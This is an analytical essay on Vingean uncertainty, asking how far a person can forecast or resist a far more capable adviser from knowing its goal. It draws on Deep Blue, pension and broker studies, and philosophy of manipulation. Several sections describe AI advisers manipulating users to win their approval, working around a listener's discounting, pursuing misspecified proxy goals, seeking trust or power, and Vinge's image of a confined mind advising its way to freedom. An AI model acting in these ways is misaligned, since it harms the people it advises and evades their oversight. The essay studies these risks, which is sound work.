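# Knowing a superhuman adviser's goal without being able to predict its advice

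## What can be known about an agent more capable than oneself

A person playing chess against a much stronger program cannot predict its next move but can predict with some confidence who will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names this state of mind, in which someone is unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve. She makes a goal-based forecast, derived from the agent's goal and its ability to achieve it, without needing to predict the steps in between. The same uncertainty can arise about an adviser, a person or system that affects the world only through what it tells someone who then chooses. The person being advised still has to make a decision, and knowing the adviser's goal may or may not help her make it.

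The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in each position. Its programmers were nowhere near that good, so they could not have predicted all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The rule does not apply to noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn to play perfectly. Deep Blue's programmers did know that it would try to win, because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves.

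Predicting whether Deep Blue would beat Kasparov required an estimate of its strength as well as knowledge of its goal, and its estimated strength was close to his. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that he had thought a draw was the most likely result of the 1997 match, and still expected one going into the final game.

In a comment under Arbital's entry on the principle, a reader fairly objects that anyone could, in theory, find Deep Blue's next move by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Campbell puts the machine's speed at 100 to 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one position a second without sleeping would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle concerns what people can foresee without a machine's help, whereas someone with a second copy of the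 program can simply run it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, make this point about current assistants, whose recommendations other people can often anticipate or reproduce by querying the same tool. Those people then have the recommendation in advance, though they may understand it no better than before.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues for the principle by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions, which would make her as intelligent as it is, and by definition nobody is. This seems too quick, because the owner of the second copy makes the same decisions without being any more intelligent. Yampolskiy also acknowledges that statistical prediction that beats chance remains possible.

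Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed his "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he meant to follow it with the important story, with a human hero. When he tried something of the kind, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that every writer who imagines a mind greater than the writer's own has the same problem. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the idea from fiction to the real future, describing writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". That is a stronger claim than Vingean uncertainty, because it implies that even the outcome can't be foreseen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom,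 in a comment that Yampolskiy reproduces, replied that superintelligent agents would have great power to make the world fit their values, so anyone who knew those values could predict a lot about the result.

### The random player

A person can know the outcome of an agent's actions without being able to predict any of them. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, explores how this is possible by comparing a strong chess player with a random one. Arbital repeats the comparison using Deep Blue and an invented player called RandomBlue.

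In each position, a forecaster assigns a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make. She is a much weaker player, but her probabilities can still be well calibrated, meaning that moves she gives a 10 percent chance are played about one time in ten. She can be calibrated even if she has no idea which move Deep Blue will choose. If there are twenty legal moves, she can give each of them 5 percent. RandomBlue chooses its move at random according to her probabilities. If she gives 40 percent to exchanging knights and 1 percent to giving up the queen, RandomBlue will, on average, exchange knights 40 times in 100 and give up its queen once.

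She therefore assigns the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily.

Deep Blue estimates its chance of winning after each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, while RandomBlue picks its move from the list at random. Suppose each player gives up its queen, a move the forecaster thought poor and had given the same low probability in both cases. From Deep Blue's move, she learns that it rated the sacrifice above the exchange of knights and every other legal move, so she has most likely missed something and is doing worse than she believed. From RandomBlue's move, she learns only that chance selected a move she had good reason to think poor, and she expects to win sooner.

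Suppose that in every position five percent of the forecaster's probability rests on blunders. Over forty moves the random player, RandomBlue, will make at least one blunder with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. It plays worse than the forecaster herself, who would always pick the best move she could see. She has to leave some probability on dreadful moves because she cannot always tell them from brilliant ones. This answers the objection, raised by some readers of Yudkowsky's essay, that a good forecaster would give dreadful moves a probability of zero.

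None of this could happen to a logically omniscient reasoner, one who sees every consequence of what she already knows. She would know what each move was worth before anyone made it, so a strong player's choice could teach her nothing about its value. Ordinary people do learn from the choice, which is why their beliefs about how the game will end contain more information than their beliefs about the individual moves.

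Inferring skill from a surprising move can be a mistake, and it seems to have been one in the first game of the 1997 match. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports an account by one of the machine's designers that a glitch stopped Deep Blue from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random move, which Kasparov took for deeper strategy. Kasparov won that game, but the author Nate Silver has argued that the move badly shook his confidence. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, who retells the story, doubts that anyone will ever fully know how it affected Kasparov's play. Kasparov's reasoning was sound for a machine that always plays the move it rates highest, and he could not have known from the board that Deep Blue had not done so this time.

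Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, published a day after the first essay, explains what a weak player can mean by calling Kasparov a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player would make the same guesses about either man's next move. His belief still has content because it concentrates probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss would count against it. In the essay's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city she doesn't know. She is confident that they will arrive, though she cannot predict any of the turns. To predict this, she must believe that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. She does not need to know where in the city they started.

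Readers replied that this is nothing special. People can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on, and a pinball ends in the hole at the bottom whatever it hits on the way. The thermostat is a good comparison because it too acts to bring about a particular result. The pinball is closer to RandomBlue. As another reader pointed out, someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out from them alone where the ball would finish, but someone who knew the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would also need to know that he is trying to win in order to predict that he will.

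### From opponent to adviser

In a variant of the airport story, the friend stays at home and reads out directions over the phone while the visitor drives. The friend knows as much as before and the visitor still can't foresee much, but he is now her adviser.

Vinge argued that confining a superhuman mind would be impractical. He asked his reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, with only limited data access to the outside. Over the years, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The prisoner wants to escape but can affect the outside only through masters who choose to act on the advice.

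An adviser can achieve its goal only through someone else's choices. Deep Blue's moves took effect whether Kasparov liked them or not, but the visitor can ignore her friend's instruction to turn left, however skilled he is. Predicting the outcome from his goal therefore also requires predicting how far she will follow his advice.

The visitor may also be unsure whose side her friend is on. Chess players don't have this difficulty, because the rules make their interests opposite, so a strong opponent's surprising move is always unwelcome. With an adviser, the meaning of a surprise depends on the adviser's goal. Demski's *Vingean Agency* describes Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more, and who knows that she wants cheese. When Alice unexpectedly turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese to the left. Similarly, if the friend wants only to get the visitor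 to her plane, a strange instruction is evidence of a faster road that she didn't know about. If he wants something else, the instruction is evidence about where to find that instead. If she doesn't know his goal, she can tell that the instruction is significant but not whether it is good for her.

Suppose the friend's cousin owns a restaurant by the harbour, and the friend would like the visitor to eat there before her flight. She follows his directions, which take her to the harbour, and has lunch. Recognising influence means being able to tell that a choice went as it did because of the adviser's goal. In this case, the visitor would have to know that she took the harbour road because of the cousin. To know that, she needs some idea of what the friend would have told her if there had been no restaurant, because the harbour road may also be the quickest way to the airport. She can't settle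 this by seeing the restaurant, even if she has heard about the cousin. Contesting influence means being able to refuse, correct or redirect advice so that the outcome changes, for example by turning round or insisting on the motorway.

Either ability can exist without the other. A visitor who follows the road signs whenever they differ from her friend's directions over the telephone may never pass the harbour, or learn that he wanted her to. Another may understand exactly what the friend is doing and drive to the restaurant anyway, because she is lost, the plane leaves in two hours and his are the only directions she has. Her problem is the capability gap, the difference between his knowledge of the city and hers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, makes a similar observation about an adult who helps a toddler pursue the toddler's own goals.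 The adult has to be more capable than the toddler to be of use, and for that reason the toddler "can't be a very good supervisor".

Routinely discounting all advice does not protect a listener from an adviser who can anticipate the discount. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, an adviser has a target and picks the recommendation that brings the listener's final decision as close to it as possible. The listener averages the recommendation with her own prior estimate. If she starts at 100 and gives both figures equal weight, an adviser who wants her to end at 120 recommends 140, so her caution changes the recommendation but not the outcome. The calculation assumes that he knows her starting estimate and her weights, and that she never asks why he said 140. People do discount advice in roughly this way. In an online forecasting experiment with 69 participants, people left about a third of the weight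 on their own first judgement in the rounds that showed recommendations from two AI sources.

### Four things to know about an adviser's goal

"Knowing the adviser's goal" can mean several things, and the visitor might know some of them without the rest. She might know that her friend has some purpose besides getting her to her flight. She might know that he wants to steer her towards the harbour. She might know his method, such as whether he invents traffic jams or always tells the truth and favours his cousin only when two roads are equally fast. She might also know the purpose of a particular piece of advice, such as whether "left at the church" is meant to avoid roadworks or to get her to stop for lunch.

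Someone can know an agent's goal and method without understanding a particular action. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal and, having built it, knew its method as well as anyone could, but an individual move could still puzzle them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) examines the same problem in AlphaZero, a later program of superhuman strength. AlphaZero has the same goal in every game, but the purpose of a particular move depends on the position. The researchers extracted concepts from the program and turned them into chess puzzles with solutions. In the version published by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried such puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions, and all four improved. They had known from the start that AlphaZero's goal was to win, but that had not been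 enough to find its moves. Studying the solutions helped them find more of those moves, though this was shown for only four people, who were already among the world's best chess players.

Most people who take advice from a far more capable system will not have that kind of preparation. The relevant case for them is one where they know the direction of the adviser's goal, and perhaps something of its method, but cannot tell what a particular recommendation is for. The visitor is in this position when her friend tells her to turn left. She has heard about the cousin's restaurant, but she does not know the city, so she cannot tell whether the turn is meant to take her there.

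## What a known goal lets a person forecast

Suppose an adviser wants its user to save more for retirement, and she knows this. She consults it about her pension, but also about which job to take, where to live and how to spend her weekends, and it knows more than she does about all of them. She can forecast that her savings will rise, whatever it tells her along the way. Her forecast rests on four premises:

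1. She is right about what the adviser wants.
2. The adviser is competent in the matters it advises on.
3. She follows its advice.
4. Nothing equally capable pushes the other way.

Apart from the one about following advice, these are also the premises behind a forecast that Deep Blue will win.

### When a premise fails

The user needs some way to learn the adviser's goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists three ways of predicting what a superintelligent agent will want. The most direct is to know what goal its designers meant to give it, which works only if they succeeded. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews cases in which designers failed. In one case, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

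Retirement savings resemble the keys, since people want them for what they make possible later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how little confusion between the two it takes to do serious damage. In its main example, an agent that reaches its final goal gets a large reward, M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designers mistakenly attach a reward of M/20 to an intermediate step, the agent does best by staying at that step for ever. When M is 100 and the ordinary state lasts a thousand turns and gives no reward, going for the final goal earns about 0.1 a turn, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5. An adviser with a similar flaw would keep telling its user to save and never advise her to stop work and spend the money. If she believed that its goal was a comfortable retirement, she would correctly forecast the advice to save but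 wrongly expect it to tell her to retire eventually.

Thorstad doubts that highly capable systems will go so badly wrong. He expects such errors to become rarer and narrower as developers train systems on a wider range of situations. He also described the keys case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which replied that hoarding keys would defeat the purpose of the game. The reply is good evidence that the model can distinguish keys from chests, but much weaker evidence of what it would do after training on a faulty reward.

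*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more radical objection, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, there may be no fact about the adviser's goal for the user to get right. But much of the research that the paper criticises attributes goals to a system only because this helps to explain and predict its behaviour. The user could settle for a description of the adviser's goal that does the same, provided it keeps predicting well in new situations. Such a description can fail this test. For example, "it wants to open chests" predicted the program's behaviour well until the program reached a place with too many keys.

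If the adviser understands pensions but not employers, it might send her to a firm that has a generous pension scheme but closes a year later. She would have been right about its goal, but her savings would still fall. She also cannot infer that the adviser is competent because its advice surprises her. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a program can be less competent than people and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options they rarely consider. Competence also makes the forecast more precise. In a simple illustration in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), the probabilities of an agent's possible end states jump around while it optimises weakly. As optimisation grows stronger, all the probability collects at the state the agent values most.

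People do not always follow the plans others make for them. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, studied British employees whose employers had to enrol them in a pension, and 14 percent of the sample opted out. Unlike automatic enrolment, advice has no effect until someone acts on it, so the user might well ignore a larger share of what her adviser tells her.

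By turning down some of the advice, she resists the adviser's influence over her flat or her job, but she may end up with much the same savings. If she refuses to move to a cheaper flat, the adviser can recommend a better-paid job, and if she refuses that, it can suggest holidays closer to home. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, in which a capable agent that is prevented from using one means turns to the next best. The forecast therefore requires only that she follow enough of the advice.

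Finally, suppose her bank also provides an assistant, which wants her to borrow, and she trusts it just as much. She can predict little about her savings from the two goals unless she also knows which assistant is better at getting what it wants. Bostrom similarly qualifies his own predictions, writing that other powerful agents complicate them in ways nobody yet fully understands.

### What the goal leaves open

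Even when all the premises hold, the user can forecast only those features of her life that the adviser's goal depends on. Suppose she takes home £2,400 a month and the adviser's goal is for her to save at least £400 of it. She can divide the other £2,000 in any way and meet the goal equally well. To save the £400, she might have to give up a job she would have loved, a home near her sister, or a friendship that depends on expensive weekends away. She cannot predict which one the adviser will recommend giving up, because that depends on facts about employers, rents and her own habits that the adviser knows better than she does.

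She can forecast more if the adviser wants her to save as much as possible. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, and a machine receives a goal that mentions only some of them. The machine always prefers more of the attributes in its goal, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The paper proves that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal. It would prefer that result, so it could not have settled.

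In a world like this the user could also forecast what would happen to her job, home and friendships, since the adviser would leave her with as little of each as possible. She still couldn't forecast which would suffer first. But this relies on two strong assumptions, that the adviser always wants more savings, however much the user already has, and that everything she values competes with saving for the same resources. A friendship with a neighbour costs almost nothing, so an adviser that cared only about savings would have no reason to interfere with it. Even a goal that included everything the user cares about might not keep her safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, which builds on this model, finds conditions under which an agent can care about all the attributes people care about and still have a goal that is catastrophic for them.

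The British pension scheme shows the same pattern on a large scale, although it involved a policy rather than an adviser. The government wanted people to save more for retirement, and the law required employers to enrol their staff in a pension. For about 160,000 small employers the starting date was effectively random, so researchers could compare employees enrolled earlier with those enrolled later. In Beshears and colleagues' revised figures, each extra month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average enrolled employee's pension savings. Anyone who knew the policy's aim could have forecast an increase. Each month also added £7 of unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans, and £120 to the average mortgage balance. A pessimist might have forecast the extra debt, but would then probably have expected more loan defaults too. Instead, defaults fell, which surprised the researchers.

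Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when a person cannot hold its options in her mind. This depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, where it will find moves he would never consider, but he can easily contain its options off the board, because he knows it won't knock over the pieces. In the strong form, a person would not recognise the agent's solution even if she saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. She could understand cooling a house with river water, but she does not know the facts that make the air conditioner work.

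How much of the user's life the savings adviser can affect depends on what she consults it about. If she asks only about pension funds, she can be fairly sure that its advice won't end a friendship. Once she also asks about jobs, homes and weekends, its advice could affect almost any part of her life. She can limit its effects by asking about fewer things, but then she loses its help with the rest.

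### Means that serve many goals

Sometimes a person can forecast an agent's means without knowing its goal. In an Arbital example, people find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Bostrom claims more generally that some means, such as staying in existence and acquiring information, help with so many final goals that most intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An adviser can achieve almost any goal more easily if its user trusts it, tells it a lot and keeps coming back. A user who knew nothing about its goal might therefore forecast that it would encourage her to do all three.

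Thorstad objects that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an adviser that wants its user to save money might also want her to feel free to go elsewhere. To forecast how hard it will try to keep her, she needs to know what else it values.

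*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) states the idea more carefully. Tarsney supposes that an agent's final goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, and asks whether most such goals would make it rational to seek power. He finds some truth in the claim, but he also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its final goals. If an adviser has to choose between asking about its user's salary and asking about her friends, which answer gives it more power depends on its goal. Tarsney thinks the forecast that an agent will seek power is more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An adviser that works through one person's choices normally has no such chance. Its user can reasonably expect it to seek her trust, but she has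 little basis for forecasting how it would do so.

### Surprising advice

Now suppose the user doesn't know her adviser's goal, only how common each kind of adviser is. Of every 1,000 advisers, 900 are aligned, meaning their goal is the user's own interest, and 100 are opposed to it. Aligned advisers give surprising advice 20 percent of the time, and following that advice helps in 95 percent of cases. Opposed advisers give surprising advice 60 percent of the time, and following that advice helps in 5 percent of cases. These figures are illustrative.

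If each adviser gives one piece of advice, 180 aligned advisers and 60 opposed ones will say something surprising. Surprising advice should therefore lower a user's confidence that her adviser is aligned from 90 percent to 75 percent (180 in 240), because opposed advisers give surprising advice three times as often. Following the advice helps in 171 of the 180 aligned cases and 3 of the 60 opposed ones, or 72.5 percent of the time (174 in 240). Since the advice is still more likely to help than not, she should not reject it automatically.

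If 990 of the 1,000 advisers are aligned, 198 aligned and 6 opposed advisers give surprising advice. When her adviser surprises her, there is then about a 97 percent chance that it is aligned and about a 92 percent chance that following its advice helps. She may have heard the same words in both cases and understood them equally poorly.

| Advisers who are aligned | Chance of alignment after surprising advice | Chance that following it helps |
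|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 72.5% |
| 99% | about 97% | about 92% |

Whether she should follow the advice also depends on how much she could gain or lose. If the advice has a 72.5 percent chance of being good, following it is worthwhile on average as long as the loss from bad advice is less than about 2.6 times the gain from good advice. At 92 percent, the limit is about 12 times. A surprising suggestion to switch pension funds might be worth following in both populations, while a surprising suggestion to sell her house might be worth following only in the second.

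If she learned her adviser's goal, the chance that surprising advice would help her would become either 95 percent or 5 percent, even if she understood the advice no better. Without knowing the goal, she has to rely on aligned and opposed advisers continuing to surprise her at their current rates. An opposed adviser that knew she was counting surprises could surprise her only 20 percent of the time, as an aligned one does, and surprises would then give her no evidence of which kind she had.

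### What would have happened without the advice

Suppose the user follows her adviser's suggestions, takes a job with a better pension and saves £400 a month, as she forecast. To recognise the adviser's influence, she would need to know what she would have done without it. If she would have saved £400 anyway, the adviser made no difference to her savings, though it may still have changed which job she took. If she would have saved £150, the adviser added the other £250. Her forecast is correct in both cases, so she cannot use its success to work out which case she is in.

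Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, tried to supply this missing comparison for members of a retirement plan at Oregon's public universities. Until late 2007, new members could choose a provider whose brokers gave advice in person. Chalmers and Reuter report in a 2018 draft that the brokers' clients put significantly more money into the funds that paid brokers higher fees. A client who knew how her broker was paid could have forecast this, but she could not have deduced from his pay what she would have held without him.

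In November 2007 the plan closed the brokers' provider to new members and added another, whose default was a target-date fund, a fund whose mix of investments is set to suit the saver's age. The researchers used members' age, pay, education and other characteristics to estimate who would have wanted a broker. Among new members in the quarter most likely to want one, 47.5 percent chose a target-date fund, against 28.7 percent in the quarter least likely to. The researchers concluded that many of the brokers' clients would have held target-date funds if the plan had offered those funds instead of brokers. The clients' actual investments earned significantly less after fees than target-date funds did, even after adjusting for risk. In their draft, the researchers attribute about half of the shortfall to broker fees, which averaged 0.90 percent a year.

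The comparison changes if the alternative is a money market fund, a low-risk investment that was another provider's default. Members who seemed likely to want a broker and had one took more market risk than similar members without one, which gave them a chance of higher returns. They also paid higher commissions and earned less for the risk they took. So the same advice could be worse than no advice for one client and better for another, depending on what each would have done without it.

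Researchers could estimate the brokers' effect because the plan's rules changed and some people lost access to them, and the British pension scheme's effect because employers started it at different times. Both estimates were averages across a group. An individual user lives only one version of her life, so she can't make that comparison for herself. She could learn from such estimates that advisers like hers generally push people towards certain jobs, but not whether hers had pushed her.

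### Refusing on direction alone

A person may not need to recognise an adviser's influence to contest it. If a chess opponent suggests a move, a player can ignore it without working out what is wrong with it, because she knows he wants her to lose. The better he is at chess, the more reason she has to ignore him, because a stronger player can set a trap that is harder to see. Knowing an adviser's goal therefore lets a much less capable person protect herself without following any of the adviser's reasoning. Refusing every suggestion also deals with the nearest unblocked strategy, since the adviser has no other suggestion to fall back on.

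Knowing that an adviser opposes her does not by itself tell a person what to do instead. If she has two job offers and the adviser recommends the worse one, she can take the other. If she has twenty possible moves and it recommends a bad one, she still has to choose among the other nineteen using only her own judgment.

Refusing all advice is also too crude a response to most advisers, because their goals conflict with their users' only in part. The savings adviser's user partly shares its goal. Much of its advice about pensions may be excellent, and she would lose that along with the advice to give up her weekends. To keep only the good advice, she would have to know which advice was good, and she can't work that out from the direction of the adviser's goal.

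How much a user loses by refusing advice depends on what she can do without the adviser. Chalmers and Reuter argue that a client should accept even biased advice if she expects to be better off following it than choosing alone. The user's alternative also affects the figure of 5 percent for surprising advice from an opposed adviser. Advice helps if it improves on her alternative, so the worse that alternative is, the more often even an opposed adviser's suggestion will help.

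An adviser can exploit a client's lack of good alternatives. Chalmers and Reuter describe a model by the economists Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny in which the broker's fee divides the benefit of the advice between broker and client. The worse the client's alternative, the larger the benefit and the higher the fee. The client may know exactly what the broker is doing and still be right to pay, because refusing would leave her worse off.

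In Oregon, the people who most wanted brokers tended to be younger, lower-paid and less educated, so they were probably among those least able to manage alone. Yet Chalmers and Reuter conclude that few if any of them would have been harmed if the plan had replaced the brokers with target-date funds even earlier. They lost little by doing without brokers because somebody else had provided a good alternative that required no financial knowledge. It is harder to see an equivalent for someone choosing a job or a home, who would have to rely on her own judgement.

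## When the adviser's goal concerns the person advised

An adviser's goal might be that its user's life goes well, that she approves of the result, or that she gets what she would want after careful thought. The evidence of its success then lies partly in her own judgement, which its advice can change. Advice has less influence over the evidence when the goal is to win a chess game or increase savings. The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, so nothing a strong program tells a player can turn a checkmate against her into a victory, and anyone with a record of the game can check who won. A bank statement shows savings almost as clearly.

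Suppose a cellist asks a far more capable adviser whether to leave her orchestra and retrain as a lawyer. It says she should, and for the next two years she discusses most of her decisions with it. At the end she says she is glad she switched. She may be glad because law suits her, as the adviser foresaw, or because the conversations taught her to care more about money and less about music, until she was bound to be glad. She would sincerely say the same thing in both cases, so her answer doesn't show which explanation is right.

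### Three goals

Three hypothetical advisers are all competent, and each has a user who knows the adviser's goal and follows its advice. The first adviser's goal is for its user to win her chess game. The second adviser's goal is for its user's systolic blood pressure to be below 130 when a clinic measures it a year from now. The third adviser's goal is for its user to endorse the outcome afterwards.

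| Adviser's goal | Goal-based forecast | What would count against the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The user wins | She wins the game | She draws or loses |
| The user is healthier by a set measure | The clinic reads below 130 | The clinic reads 130 or more |
| The user endorses the outcome afterwards | She is glad she took the advice | She regrets it |

The health adviser cannot lower her blood pressure reading by persuasion alone. A low reading is only one part of being healthy, and the adviser might even persuade her that blood pressure doesn't matter. But the clinic would still have the reading, and someone else could look it up.

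An adviser that wants endorsement can succeed either by giving good counsel or by changing the user. Regret would show that the adviser had failed, but a glad user may have been either well advised or changed. Suppose 1,000 such advisers have one user each, 900 give good counsel, and 100 try to change the user. Good decisions sometimes turn out badly, so assume 80 percent of the well-counselled users are glad afterwards. If the other 100 advisers succeed only 40 percent of the time, a glad user has about a 95 percent chance of having had good counsel (720 in 760). If they succeed 99 percent of the time, that chance is about 88 percent (720 in 819), slightly below the 90 percent she started with. With these illustrative figures, when the advisers that try to change users are more capable, a user's gladness is easier to forecast but less useful as evidence of good counsel.

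For some decisions, endorsement fails as a test even when nobody is trying to change the user. Lawyers and economists often ask whether a policy makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test has no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever option they choose. The cellist might have been just as glad to stay in the orchestra. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the test in *Nudge*, which recommends steering people gently towards better choices, and that the book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one.

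### Hidden influence

Philosophers disagree about what separates counsel from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes an influential account by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily notice. Other philosophers say that what the manipulator hides is his intention.

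Telling the cellist the adviser's goal removes the wrong if it lies in a hidden intention, but only part of the wrong if it lies in a hidden influence, because she still doesn't know how the advice is meant to lead her to that goal. She may not understand why the advice is good, just as a patient may not understand why a drug works. The patient still knows that she takes the drug because she trusts her doctor, so the influence on her isn't hidden. But the cellist may also not understand why the advice convinced her. Perhaps the adviser always brought up law after a bad rehearsal. Knowing the goal would not be enough to reveal that hidden influence.

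Open influence can be manipulative too. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone is open about what he wants, and so are most people who use guilt to get their way. Disclosing its goal would not stop an adviser from reproaching the cellist every morning for not having applied to law school.

### Bypassing reason

Another account holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A strict reading of this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal messages as popularly imagined, while a loose one covers every non-rational influence, including graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would call manipulative. The surgeon in one of the encyclopedia's examples falls somewhere in between. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. A patient who knows that her surgeon favours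 the operation has a reason to ask for both figures, but only if she also knows that the wording matters. A far more capable adviser might use techniques that nobody has yet described.

A user can reasonably defer to advice whose basis she can't follow, even if doing so may seem to bypass her own reasoning. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) describes treating an adviser as a "guru", which roughly means believing what one expects the adviser would believe if the adviser also had one's own evidence. Knowing the adviser's goal helps a user decide whether the adviser deserves this treatment, so on this account disclosing the goal does some good.

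Knowing the adviser's goal can also make a person easier to manipulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that manipulation uses people's reasoning to undermine their efforts to respond to their reasons. The cellist might reason that the adviser wants her to be glad and is good at getting what it wants, so she will be glad if she follows its advice. Her reasoning is sound, but it could lead her into a change that she would have refused if she had foreseen it.

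### Manipulation that nobody intends

Many accounts assume a manipulator with intentions, which an AI system may not have. Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, focus on manipulative behaviour that systems may learn without their designers intending it. They count a system as manipulating if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* suggests leaving intentions out, since algorithms seem to have none and their makers need not intend manipulation either. Functions may replace intentions in these accounts. In an example from Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, a subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking users in, which explains its design.

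If nobody intends the influence, a company can be sincere and still wrong when it discloses its adviser's goal. It might tell the cellist that the adviser aims at her wellbeing, even though training on users' approval has given the adviser the function of winning approval.

### Choices a person would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation by its effects alone. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has been given all the relevant information available to humanity, such as whatever is on the public internet. She has also had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the choice, though she need not think well or draw the right conclusions.

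Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put people in similar conditions and see what those people endorse. He wants to avoid asking what is truly good for a person, because an AI system built to promote the truly good might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly believe the vaccine is safe. He also argues for holding AI to stricter standards than people, because people's roughly equal abilities limit how far they can exploit one another. He writes that he trusts navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants.

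Without the adviser, the cellist would have stayed in the orchestra. Suppose that under semi-ideal conditions, with salary figures, other musicians' accounts of changing career and several months to think, she would judge law school the worse choice for someone in her position. Advice that tends to send her there is then manipulative, even if she is later glad she went. Disclosing the adviser's goal helps only if it changes what she does, because she can know the goal and still be manipulated. Tarsney says that people can likewise know an advertisement is manipulating them and still fall for it. On this account, an adviser could also hide its goal without being manipulative, provided it led her to choices she would endorse under those conditions. Anyone who thinks the secrecy itself is wrong will find that hard to accept.

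The definition works poorly when the adviser is far more capable than the person advised. Suppose the adviser works out from public records that the orchestra will close in three years. The cellist could read the same records for months without reaching that conclusion, so under semi-ideal conditions she would still choose to stay. The adviser's correct advice to leave would then count as manipulative. The adviser could publish its reasoning, which would add to the available information, but she might not be able to follow that either.

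A long series of conversations causes a different problem, because the definition applies to one statement at a time. Each remark might be acceptable by the standards the woman held when she heard it, but earlier remarks had already changed her slightly. After two years, the cellist who first asked for advice is a law student, and someone has to decide whether to judge the advice by the standards she had then or the ones she has now.

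Tarsney would test a system directly by comparing the choices people make before they hear from it, the choices they make afterwards, and the choices they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as researchers can manage. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. He therefore proposes using other AI systems to add context to misleading statements, supported by rules of "extreme transparency". These rules would require anyone publishing AI-generated content to disclose the model and version, the prompt, and the full unedited output. If a law school had instructed the adviser to recruit students, the cellist could see this in the prompt, but the prompt would not reveal a tendency the model had picked up in training.

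### The argument that there is no line

Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that anyone will find a principled line between counsel and manipulation, or at least one that is useful for designing AI. Nothing about a person settles exactly what she wants in the long run, and other people can change her goals. The cellist may never have had a settled view on how much music matters compared with money, in which case the adviser had no prior answer to respect or override.

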